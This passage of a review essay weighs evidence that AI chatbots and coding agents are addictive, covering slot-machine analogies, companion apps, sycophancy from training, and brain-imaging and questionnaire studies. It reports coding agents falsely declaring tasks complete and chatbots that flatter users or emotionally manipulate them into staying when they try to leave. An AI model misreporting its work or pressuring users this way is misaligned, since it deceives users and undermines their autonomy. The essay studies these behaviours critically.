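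Uncertainty can therefore sustain a habit without making its value grow endlessly. On this theory, a gamble that pays 0.5 on average is worth the same as a certain 0.5, so a gambler who prefers the gamble must have some other reason. Redish suggests that gamblers explain away their losses, which could be that reason. If they learned twice as much from wins as from losses, they would overrate the gamble, but its value in this example would settle at about 0.67 rather than keep rising.

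It is also unclear how unpredictable chatbots are. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, suggest that people may come to rely on ChatGPT because its replies are "consistent and predictable", unlike other people's. Both may be true, since a chatbot's manner can be steady while the quality of its answers varies. But if predictable and unpredictable replies both count as signs of addictiveness, the theory becomes hard to refute. A good test would compare two chatbots whose answers were equally good on average, one consistent in quality and one erratic, and see whether people returned more often to the erratic one.

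### Which uses resemble a gamble?

The slot-machine analogy fits some uses of AI better than others. It fits image generation fairly well, because someone who wants a picture of a dragon can press the same button twenty times and get twenty dragons, and the next one might always be better. Each try takes little effort and chance largely determines the result, which is close to a variable-ratio schedule. The analogy is weaker for factual questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol, because the user has no reason to ask again after getting an answer.

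Rewriting a prompt falls somewhere in between. Users can learn which wording works, which reduces their uncertainty, whereas gamblers can't get better at pressing a slot machine's button, although many think they can.

Even the image generator differs from a slot machine, because a person who needs a picture can stop when a good one appears, whereas a gambler's winnings pay for more gambling. The analogy would be closer for someone who no longer needs the picture and generates images just to see what comes up.

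### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that plans changes to software, edits the files and runs the code. Some people now build whole programs by describing what they want and barely reading the code, which is known as vibe coding. If the program doesn't work, they can ask the agent to try again, so vibe coding seems like a promising place to look for the slot-machine effect.

Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, compares vibe coding to gambling on slot machines. On modern machines, a player can bet 20 cents, get 15 cents back and hear celebratory noises despite losing 5 cents. Gambling researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. Thomas thinks hundreds of lines of new code can have the same effect if the bugs aren't discovered until weeks later. She quotes the developer Armin Ronacher, who wrote that when he first got hooked on Claude, "I did not sleep."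 He spent two months prompting it and built many tools he hardly used.

Thomas also cites a trial by the evaluation group METR in which developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. This is a good example of a disguised loss, but the developers were using early-2025 tools. Agents have become far more capable since then, and the comparison with losing bets becomes less apt as their code works more often.

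In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 41 per cent said they often found that an agent had reported a task complete when parts were missing or broken. But 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload, and 72 per cent said agents made coding more enjoyable.

Agents may also make it harder to know when to stop. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested five AI models on 60 codebases by repeatedly asking them to tidy the code. All five kept editing when nothing more needed changing, and they often reversed an earlier decision to stop when asked again. A developer who waits for the agent to say the work is finished could therefore wait a long time.

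Evidence that developers use agents compulsively is weaker. LeadDev's *'Addictive' agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) describes people coding through nights and weekends and cites a rise in code changes saved outside working hours. These records show when people work, but not whether they tried to stop. Deadlines or enthusiasm for a new tool could produce the same pattern.

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity while 11 students programmed. Each student spent 20 minutes with an agent that edited the code and 20 minutes with a chat assistant that mostly left the editing to the student. The researchers compared electrical activity over the left and right sides of the front of the head. Relatively more activity on the left is a rough sign of approach motivation, the impulse to move towards something.

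The measure stayed near neutral when students used the agent, even on their own projects, whereas a tool that worked like a slot machine might be expected to produce a strong pull towards the screen. Strong readings in either direction made up 5 per cent of the two-second samples with the agent and 21 per cent with the chat assistant. Schutz and colleagues call this "interest atrophy". The result does not support the slot-machine account, but the study is small, and one combination of tool and project had usable recordings from only three people. The measure also does not detect craving, and a habit might take much longer than 20 minutes to form.

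Developers' answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. More than half answered "often" or "very often" on most of the ten items about addiction-related behaviour, such as using AI for longer than intended or feeling restless without it. But when asked how a day without the tools would affect their work, 35 said it would make little or no difference, and 45 said they would be slower or less efficient. Few mentioned an emotional reaction.

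De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that the use is mostly habitual rather than compulsive. That may be right, but a question about a day's work mainly measures task reliance. People who had repeatedly failed to cut down would have had little reason to mention it.

In the interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), several computing students compared their AI use to addiction, although the interviewers never used the word. The students felt guilty about harming their own learning and powerless to stop. One said "you get that response back immediately". This student was describing fast, dependable help with work that is hard to do alone, which is unlike the suspense of a slot machine.

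### Gradual display and notifications

Five of the eight chatbots that Shen and Yoon inspected, including ChatGPT and Claude, displayed their answers word by word, while Gemini and Copilot used a fade-in effect. Shen and Yoon treat these displays as cues that predict a reward, like the graphics on a slot machine, and think they may encourage people to seek more replies.

This is probably the weakest of the four proposals. Language models generate text piece by piece, so showing each piece as it arrives lets users start reading before the answer is finished. The display appears before bad answers as well as good ones, and on the prediction-error account, a cue that doesn't predict how good the reward will be should not cause much of a surge. A company could easily test the idea by giving randomly chosen users the whole answer at once and comparing how often they and other users return.

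Notifications could more plausibly encourage heavy use because they reach people who are doing something else. Character.AI emails users when a character starts a conversation. Shen and Yoon suggest that users may feel that the chatbot wants to talk and cares about them, and that this can release dopamine. They base this on studies finding that social media notifications contribute to heavy phone use. They propose giving users an easy way to turn notifications off.

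Playing a slot machine more often brings more wins, but checking an inbox more often does not make a message arrive sooner. Rewards that arrive at unpredictable times, as notifications do, tend to produce steady checking rather than the rapid responses of a slot machine's variable-ratio schedule.

Other features may keep people chatting simply by making it easier to continue, an explanation that doesn't rely on any special claim about dopamine. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* points to suggested prompts, autocomplete and recommended follow-up questions, which save users from having to think of what to type next.

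### How training can produce flattery

Shen and Yoon also found that ChatGPT often agreed with users whether or not they were right, and that companion chatbots such as Replika used language that made people feel heard. The proposed reward here is social approval.

Part of the reason chatbots flatter is the way companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. A standard formula connects the scores to people's choices:

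probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to an equally accurate plain one 60 per cent of the time. The formula scores the flattering reply about 0.4 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. Flattery can raise the score in every conversation, so training can make the chatbot flatter people constantly, even if they only mildly prefer it, unless something offsets the higher score.

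In the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) consider chatbots trained this way structurally vulnerable to sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and unwarranted agreement. But a reply that people prefer in a comparison won't necessarily bring them back. Someone might prefer the flattering answer in a single test and find the same tone tiresome after a month.

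In their review, Nagata and colleagues cite studies in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. These findings are worrying, but they concern people's beliefs, not their control over their chatbot use. The review also reports that people who see a chatbot as more human and empathetic tend to have more problematic use. The causation could run the other way, since people who are already attached to a chatbot may come to see it as more human. Researchers can separate these explanations by varying a chatbot's warmth at random, as they did in one month-long trial.

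Flattery also fits badly with the slot-machine account. If a chatbot praises everything, users will learn to expect praise, and the prediction error will shrink. They may still enjoy the praise and come back for it, but then it is working as an ordinary reward.

### Do companies profit from longer use?

A company's incentive to encourage heavy use depends on how it charges. Advertising income generally grows with the time people spend in an app. With a flat subscription, each extra message raises the company's computing costs but not its income, so the most profitable customer may be one who pays every month and rarely logs in. But people who never use a product tend to cancel it, so the company still has a reason to encourage regular use. Companies that charge by the amount of text processed, as many do for coding agents, earn money each time a user reruns a task, even if the attempt fails.

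Companion apps have the clearest incentive to keep people chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked at six of them. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except the wellness app Flourish sold premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues also say that many companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run. One would expect long sessions from an addictive product, but not a high dropout rate.

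Companies do not always try to prolong use. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced pop-ups to nudge users, according to 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots*. Pop-ups are easy to add and easy to ignore, so they are only modest evidence of restraint.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

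404 Media also describes a companion app, Cute AI, that begs users not to leave and offers them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". This is a dark pattern, which the Center for Democracy & Technology's report *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) defines as a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being.

De Freitas and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence on such tactics. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations, depending on the dataset. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

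The researchers then audited the six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye, and the researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Two people coded the replies and found emotional manipulation in 374 of the 1,000 (37.4 per cent) from five of the apps. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.AI and 13.5 per cent for Chai. Flourish had none, so companies can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended these replies, which might also arise from the models' training.

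To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
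| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hint of something to miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.60 |
| Physical restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 63 | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 55 | 1.46 |
| Complaint about leaving early ("You're leaving already?") | 43 | 0.98 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the polite goodbye did. The most effective one added a little over 80 seconds and about three messages. The abstract describes the effect as up to fourteenfold, a figure that is so large mainly because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost no messages.

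Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43 per cent, the person answered politely, apparently to avoid being rude. Some objected, especially to the physical restraint, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

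Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested a chatbot's hint that the user might miss something, after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both, so its effect did not depend on the user having known the chatbot for long. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated an imaginary company. The needy and physically restraining replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies therefore have the most to gain from the hint.

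People may stay longer without enjoying the conversation more because most people want to hear the end of an unfinished sentence. This is a simpler explanation than the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in drug addiction, which the behavior may also seem to fit. The experiments covered one conversation each and did not test whether anyone came back the next day. De Freitas and colleagues accept that companion apps may hold people's attention without the dopamine mechanism usually blamed for addiction. Their experiments show that a chatbot can delay a person's departure, which is a reason to object to the design even if nobody becomes addicted.

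### The "digital heroin" argument

*Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, the position paper that warns of "digital heroin", is about a product that would go further than today's chatbots. Social media feeds choose from videos that people have already made. A generative system could make a new video for each viewer, detect within seconds whether the viewer kept watching, and adjust the next one. If a company trained the system to maximise viewing time, its videos would become steadily better at holding attention.

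The paper calls for government oversight like the existing controls on addictive substances, especially for children. Its proposals include labels for addictive systems, audits, and features that deliberately slow use. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that China's internet regulator has already announced provisional measures, including usage-time quotas and reminders to check in with reality.

The incentive to hold attention is real, and a system that learns from every pause could become very good at it. The comparison with heroin is much less convincing. Viewers would come to expect good videos, as they do any other reward. To keep exceeding those expectations, the system would have to improve faster than viewers adjusted, which it could not do forever. Heroin also causes physical dependence, which videos do not. Generated video may also add little harm if existing feeds already contain more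 good videos than anyone could watch.

### Useful tools also get used often

Many of the features that supposedly make AI addictive also make it useful. People prefer fast answers to slow ones, and an assistant that remembers their preferences saves them from repeating themselves. Yankouskaya and colleagues include ChatGPT's memory and its competence at many tasks among the features that might foster dependence, though they concede that fears of addiction to it lack sufficient evidence. By the same reasoning, any tool would become more addictive as it became more useful.

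Usage figures can't establish whether heavy chatbot use is addictive. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers compared measures of user engagement with a diagnostic framework for digital addiction and concluded that most signs of addiction appear in parts of a person's life that a platform can't observe. The same pattern of use could reflect improving or worsening well-being. Bediou, Nguyen-Danse and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Dilemmas*, similarly argue that the effect of media use on well-being depends more on the psychological needs it satisfies than on the hours spent.

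This reply has limits, because a useful product can also be hard to put down. In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2025) argues that European regulation focuses too much on features such as autoplay and notifications and too little on users' psychology and circumstances. The same design may be harmless to one person and a serious problem for another. For example, a developer who reruns an agent forty times in a day may be finishing forty tasks, or may be staying up until 3 a.m. trying to fix one.

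## Brain studies of gambling, gaming and AI use

Most of the common brain imaging methods cannot detect dopamine, which limits their use in testing whether chatbots act on people as drugs do. Structural MRI produces a still picture of the brain, from which researchers estimate the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies of neurons. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which increases in active regions. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It shows very precisely when a signal occurred, but only roughly where in the brain it began.

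When researchers inject a suitable radioactive tracer, positron emission tomography (PET) comes closest to measuring dopamine in living people. *Molecular and Functional Imaging of Internet Addiction* (Zhu, Zhang and Tian, 2015) describes a common tracer, raclopride, which attaches to D2 dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with raclopride for these receptors, so if less tracer binds during a task than at rest, the brain has probably released more dopamine. A scan lasts many minutes, so PET can't detect the split-second bursts of dopamine that signal prediction errors. SPECT, a related method, uses tracers in a similar way but produces blurrier images.

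### Dopamine release during a video game

In 1998 Matthias Koepp and colleagues used PET to scan eight men at rest and while they steered a tank through a video game for money. During the game, raclopride binding in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, fell by about 13 per cent on average, with larger falls in the men who played better. *Internet and Gaming Addiction*, a review of imaging research, likens the change to the effect of injected amphetamine or methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin). It concludes that gaming "can in fact be compared to using psychoactive substances" at the biochemical level.

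That conclusion goes too far, because Koepp and colleagues studied healthy volunteers, not people who had lost control of their gaming. The match with amphetamine also depends on the dose. The men were moving their hands, concentrating and earning money while they played, and they did none of these things at rest.

Learning an ordinary skill may produce a similar result. *Changes in Striatal Dopamine Release Associated with Human Motor-Skill Acquisition* found less raclopride binding in the right putamen, which helps control movement, when people first practised a motor skill than after they had learned it.

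*The effects of ecstasy on neurotransmitter systems* summarises a later SPECT study that compared nine former ecstasy users with eight controls before and after playing a video game. Tracer binding fell by 7 to 17 per cent in the controls, depending on the region, although only one of the four changes was statistically significant. In the former users, it changed by at most 6 per cent. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a large dopamine response to a game is a sign of addiction.

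### Gamblers do not look like cocaine users

PET scans of people addicted to stimulants differ fairly consistently from those of other people. In 2017 Abhishekh Ashok and colleagues pooled 31 studies covering about 500 users of cocaine, amphetamine or methamphetamine and a similar number of controls. The users had fewer available D2 receptors and, when given a stimulant, released less dopamine. Both differences were roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as large.

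Studies of gambling disorder have not found this pattern. Luke Clark and colleagues (2012) and Isabelle Boileau and colleagues (2013) found no significant difference in D2 receptor levels between gamblers and controls. Juho Joutsa and colleagues scanned 12 gamblers and 12 controls while they played a slot-machine game. Both groups released similar amounts of dopamine, though the gamblers with worse symptoms released more. Boileau and colleagues also found that gamblers released more dopamine than controls after taking amphetamine, whereas cocaine users usually release less.

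Parkinson's patients who gamble compulsively have clearer abnormalities, but their medication acts on the dopamine system. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* cites a study in which such patients released a significant amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum while gambling for money. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* cites three other studies that found low levels of the dopamine transporter, the protein that returns dopamine to the neurons that released it. The low levels could mean either that patients have fewer nerve endings and so less dopamine, or that they have fewer transporters on each nerve ending and so more dopamine outside the cells.

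Psychiatrists classify gambling disorder as an addiction because of how gamblers behave, even though gamblers show no consistent dopamine abnormality. Normal PET scans in compulsive chatbot users would therefore count against the popular claim that chatbots alter the dopamine system as cocaine does, but would not rule out a behavioural addiction.

### Very small studies of internet addiction

Researchers have also looked for a cocaine-like pattern in people who cannot control their internet use. In 2011 Sang Hee Kim and colleagues found fewer available D2 receptors in the striatum of five men with internet addiction than in seven controls, and the men with more severe problems had fewer still. Zhu and colleagues describe two studies by their own group. In one, the group used SPECT and found fewer dopamine transporters in people with internet addiction. In the other, the group used PET on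 men with gaming disorder and found fewer available D2 receptors in the striatum after a gaming session, especially in those who had overused the internet for longer.

These results resemble the findings in stimulant users, but the samples are tiny. With groups of five and seven, a standard statistical test detects a difference only if it reaches about 1.3 standard deviations, well above the gap of 0.8 between stimulant users and controls. If heavy internet use had a moderate effect on D2 receptors, a study of this size would usually miss it, and would greatly overestimate the effect when it did find it.

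Low binding is ambiguous too, since the men may have had fewer receptors or more dopamine occupying them. The PET studies also produced conflicting results on how much energy the brain uses. According to *Neurobiological Correlates in Internet Gaming Disorder*, a study of 20 young men in South Korea found that those with gaming disorder had higher metabolism in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps people judge the value of rewards. A study of 26 young men in China found lower metabolism in the prefrontal cortex of those with the disorder.

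### Reactions to pictures and notifications

Most research on craving uses fMRI. In a cue-reactivity study, people look at pictures related to their habit while researchers record their brain activity and ask how strong an urge they feel.

*Neural substrates of cue reactivity and craving in gambling disorder* is a well-designed example. The researchers showed 19 gamblers in treatment and 19 controls gambling pictures tailored to each person, neutral pictures, and pictures of appetising food. The gamblers reacted more strongly than the controls to the gambling pictures in the left insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions that many studies link with craving. The two groups reacted similarly to the food, so the gamblers were not simply more responsive to appealing pictures in general. When the gamblers reported more craving, they also had more activity in the ventral striatum.

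In *Brain activation patterns associated with cue reactivity and craving*, Goudriaan, de Ruiter and colleagues (2010) showed gambling and smoking pictures to 17 problem gamblers, 18 heavy smokers and 17 people who neither gambled nor smoked. Gambling pictures produced a stronger response in the gamblers, including in areas that process images. Some of that response may come from familiarity or attention, since a gambler recognises details of a casino that other people overlook.

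Studies of gaming have had similar results. In 2018 Katrin Starcke and colleagues pooled 18 studies of cue reactivity in gambling, gaming and compulsive shopping, with 510 participants. Addiction-related cues activated several brain regions, including the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. Zhu and colleagues describe a study in which two brain regions reacted less to gaming pictures in people who had recovered from gaming disorder than in people who still had it. In another study, after taking the antidepressant bupropion for six weeks, gamers craved games less, played less and had a weaker prefrontal response to gaming pictures. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the drug worked, but the gamers might have improved without it.

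Smartphones can have the same effect. *Reduced gray matter and altered brain connectivity* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 35 imaging studies of problematic smartphone use. Notifications and pictures of phones activated reward circuits more strongly in people with problematic use. The reviewers emphasise that phones bring messages from other people, so these reactions may have more to do with wanting company or fearing exclusion than with the device.

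### Inferring craving from an active region

Researchers often infer a mental state from brain activity. For example, they see activity in the insula, know that craving activates the insula, and conclude that the person was craving something. This is called reverse inference, and it is risky because most brain regions are involved in many mental processes.

Suppose that a region is active in 90 per cent of moments of craving and 30 per cent of other moments, and that people in the scanner crave something 10 per cent of the time. If the region is active, then:

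chance of craving = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

Observing this activity raises the chance that a person is craving something from 10 to 25 per cent, so the person is still probably not craving anything. Inferring craving from brain activity is more reliable when people also report their cravings, as in the gambling study, or when the active region rarely responds to anything else.

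A recent study of people who watch short videos illustrates the problem. *People with short-video addiction show altered brain responses during decision-making* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 36 university students completed a questionnaire about addiction to apps such as TikTok, then accepted or refused imaginary bets in an fMRI scanner. Most people are loss-averse, so they might refuse a coin toss that would win them £110 or lose them £100. Students with more symptoms of addiction were less deterred by losses and decided faster. When considering gains, they also had less activity in the precuneus, a brain region involved in self-reflection.

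The study's lead researcher suggests that short videos may change how the brain makes decisions. But the bets didn't involve videos, so the scans can't show that the students craved them. Students who were already impulsive may also have found it harder to stop watching. Most of the 35 smartphone studies have the same uncertainty about cause because they scanned people only once.

### Brain structure in gaming disorder

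Studies of brain structure have larger samples, but their findings vary. Zhu and colleagues describe three studies of young people with gaming or internet addiction that found less grey matter, but in partly different brain regions. In 2022 Jeremy Solly and colleagues pooled 15 studies of problematic internet use, including gaming, and found that people with the problem had, on average, less grey matter in parts of the frontal lobes and the anterior cingulate cortex, which help control behaviour.

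*Network diffusion modeling predicts spatiotemporal gray matter alterations in internet gaming disorder* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 288 people with gaming disorder to 165 recreational gamers. Using recreational gamers rather than people who rarely play helps separate the disorder from the effects of gaming itself. The people with the disorder had less grey matter in the cingulate cortex, the insula and several frontal regions, and more in parts of the striatum and in the amygdala, which is important for emotion.

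Those who craved games more also tended to have larger reward regions, including the left nucleus accumbens. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.31, which means that the size of any one region accounted for only 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in craving. Cui and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate how the changes might spread through the brain over time, but they scanned each person only once, so they could not observe any spread.

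A study of drug users suggests why the choice of comparison group matters. Schwarz, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Grey Matter Volume in Substance Use*, scanned 134 people and separately measured how much they used drugs and how many problems drugs caused them. People with more problems had less grey matter in the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, even after the researchers adjusted for the amount of drug use. But after the same adjustment, the scans did not reliably predict who would have more problems a year later.

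### AI use and brain structure

*Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest imaging study of generative AI use. The researchers took structural MRI scans of 222 university students in China, whose average age was 21. The students rated how often they used chatbots in general, for help with work or study, and for emotional support or companionship.

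| Kind of use | Grades | Depression | Social anxiety | Grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.17 | No clear link | No clear link | More in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and a visual region |
| Work and study | 0.18 | No clear link | 0.14 | No clear link |
| Emotional | No clear link | 0.19 | 0.15 | Less in the left amygdala and superior temporal gyrus |

The numbers in the table are correlations, all of them small. Emotional use and depression, for instance, shared about 3.5 per cent of their variation. The links with social anxiety were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many relationships at once. The paper's abstract links both general and work-related use to a larger prefrontal cortex, but the analysis found this only for general use.

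The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex helps people plan and control their behaviour, and some studies have found it smaller in people with internet addiction. The students who used chatbots most often tended to have more grey matter there. This doesn't fit the idea that frequent use weakens self-control, but it doesn't show that chatbots improve the brain either. Ambitious students may study harder, get better grades and use every tool available. Wang and colleagues write that such a predisposition could explain the result, or that using chatbots could exercise the brain.

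The results for emotional use are more worrying, but Wang and colleagues think they may partly reflect existing distress that leads people to seek comfort from a chatbot. Only 6.8 per cent of the students, about 15 people, often used chatbots this way. The amygdala result also differs from the one in Cui and colleagues' study, which found a larger amygdala in people with gaming disorder. Wang and colleagues did not measure craving or failed attempts to cut down, so they could not tell whether any students used chatbots compulsively.

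Heavy technology use can change the brain. Wang and colleagues cite randomised trials in which two months of video-game training increased grey matter in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, while six weeks of intensive online gaming reduced it in part of the orbitofrontal cortex. To learn whether chatbots have either effect, researchers would need to assign people to use them and scan their brains before and after.

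### Studies of effort and control

The best-known brain study of AI, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is about relying on AI for a task. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded EEG from 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. They measured connectivity, which is how closely signals from different parts of the scalp rise and fall together. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written.

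Unsurprisingly, people's brains work less hard when a program does some of the writing. Kosmyna and colleagues make the more troubling claim that the effect persisted when ChatGPT users later wrote without help. But only 18 people returned for that session. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, whereas the unaided group had already done so three times, so practice could explain some of the difference. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticise the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results. Even if the finding is correct, it would be evidence of weaker engagement with a task, not of craving for ChatGPT.

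In *Lower engagement of cognitive control, attention, modulation networks and lower creativity*, Horowitz-Kraus, Kenett and colleagues used fMRI to scan 15 children aged six or seven and 16 adults during a five-minute creative conversation with ChatGPT. The adults had stronger connections than the children within and between networks that support control and attention. Despite the paper's title, the children's creativity scores did not differ from the adults'. In *Brain scans suggest first graders don't engage their control networks like adults*, Dolan (2026) reports that the researchers see the results as a reason for adults to guide children's use. That seems sensible, but children's control networks are still developing whether or not they use AI. To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, the researchers would need to scan the same children talking to a person.

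### Do chatbots activate the reward system?

A few studies relate more closely to reward. *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 42 women at a Chinese university recalled attractive virtual characters and their own boyfriends during brain imaging. Hedrih reports that highly responsive characters produced brain activity very similar to that of romantic love. But the abstract by Siyu Jin and colleagues, who ran the experiment, lists increased activity in regions involved in thought, touch and vision, none of which is a core part of the reward system.

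Approval from a chatbot may also have less effect than approval from a person. Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, recorded EEG from 40 people as they received positive, neutral or negative feedback about themselves. The researchers told them that the feedback came from another person, ChatGPT or a supposedly conscious AI, but it was random. One brain response, which reflects attention and emotional evaluation, was about 0.4 standard deviations larger when people thought the feedback came from a human rather than ChatGPT. Positive feedback increased the response whatever its supposed source. People may therefore enjoy a chatbot's flattery, though the study did not test whether they wanted more of it.

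In *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* (Park, Mansour and colleagues, 2026), 30 people read good and bad AI-generated answers during EEG. Answers that people found very satisfying increased slow brain waves (delta waves) over the sides of the head. Park and colleagues attribute this partly to "reward processing", but delta waves also change with attention and memory, so the increase alone can't establish that reward was involved. The participants were also reading prepared answers to questions they had not asked, so the study provides little evidence about the appeal of talking to a chatbot.

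No published study appears to have measured dopamine release in people using generative AI, or used brain imaging to test whether compulsive users crave it. The EEG study of programming students came closest to measuring attraction to an AI tool, and it found little. Vasiliu lists reward processing among the mechanisms that still need systematic research.

### A study that could fill the gap

A useful study would compare three groups: people who have repeatedly failed to cut down on a chatbot, people who use one just as much without trouble, and light users. The second group matters most because it would help separate compulsion from heavy use. Detecting a moderate difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two groups would take about 64 people in each, far more than any of the PET studies of internet addiction had.

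In the fMRI part, participants would see the icon of their usual chatbot and the first words of its replies, along with messages from friends, pictures of food and an app they rarely use. They would rate how much they wanted to continue and, after reading a full reply, how much they enjoyed it. If Robinson and Berridge's theory is right, the compulsive users should want the chatbot more than the untroubled heavy users do, but not enjoy it more.

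Researchers could also test for a known pattern of brain activity associated with craving. *The Neurobiological Craving Signature (NCS) predicts social craving* (2026) reports that one such pattern is also linked to a desire for company and responds to social isolation. A lonely person might therefore show this pattern in response to a companion chatbot without being addicted, so researchers would also need to measure loneliness.

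A smaller PET study could test whether talking to an AI releases dopamine. *Measurement of Striatal Dopamine Release Induced by Neuropsychological Stimulation* (Ikoma, Kimura and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses two injections of the tracer raclopride, which could let researchers compare rest with an AI conversation. For comparison, participants should also talk to a friend and play a simple gambling game on other days.

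The researchers could then ask randomly chosen light users to chat every day for several months, and scan everyone again. If dopamine release stayed high, the replies might just have kept surprising people. A reaction to the chatbot's icon would be a stronger sign of addiction if it grew over the months, especially in people who began to lose control of their use, and lasted for weeks after they stopped.

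## Questionnaires and estimates of how many people are affected

No scan or blood test can identify AI addiction, so estimates of how many people have it come from questionnaires. A scale is a questionnaire that combines a person's answers to several statements into a score. Vasiliu found at least seven scales for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies.

### How researchers build a scale

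In *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) began their questionnaire by choosing four features to measure: how far AI dominates a student's thoughts, excessive dependency, use of AI to manage mood, and harm to the rest of life. Drawing on scales for internet, smartphone and gaming addiction, they wrote 36 statements for students to rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Eight experts reviewed the statements, and the team removed 12. At this stage the team kept "Life would feel unbearable without GAI tools in my daily routine" (GAI stands for generative AI) and dropped a statement about being unable to imagine life without constant access, because the two were so similar.

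The team gave the remaining 24 statements to 429 students and ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. If students who say AI relieves their stress usually also say it cheers them up, the analysis treats both answers as signs of one underlying trait. The team then removed six more statements, which left 18 in four groups, and checked that the same groups appeared when another 490 students answered them.

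Researchers also check whether people answer the statements consistently. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is:

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. With 11 statements and an average correlation of 0.51, alpha is 0.92, which most researchers consider excellent. But asking the same question in 11 slightly different ways would produce an even higher alpha.

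None of these steps tests whether people with high scores are addicted. To find out, researchers would have to compare the scores with the judgement of clinicians who had interviewed the same people, but clinicians have no agreed diagnosis to apply.

### Three scales compared

Yu and colleagues developed the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Its 11 statements adapt the DSM criteria for internet gaming disorder and, according to Vasiliu, cover preoccupation with ChatGPT, loss of control and harm to daily life. People who used ChatGPT for longer or were more depressed scored higher, and men scored higher than women.

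People's answers to a translated scale don't always match the scale's intended structure well. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026) lists conventional standards for this match. One index of fit should be at least 0.90, and one index of error should be at most 0.08. A Turkish version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale scored 0.82 and 0.18, but its translators still called it valid and reliable.

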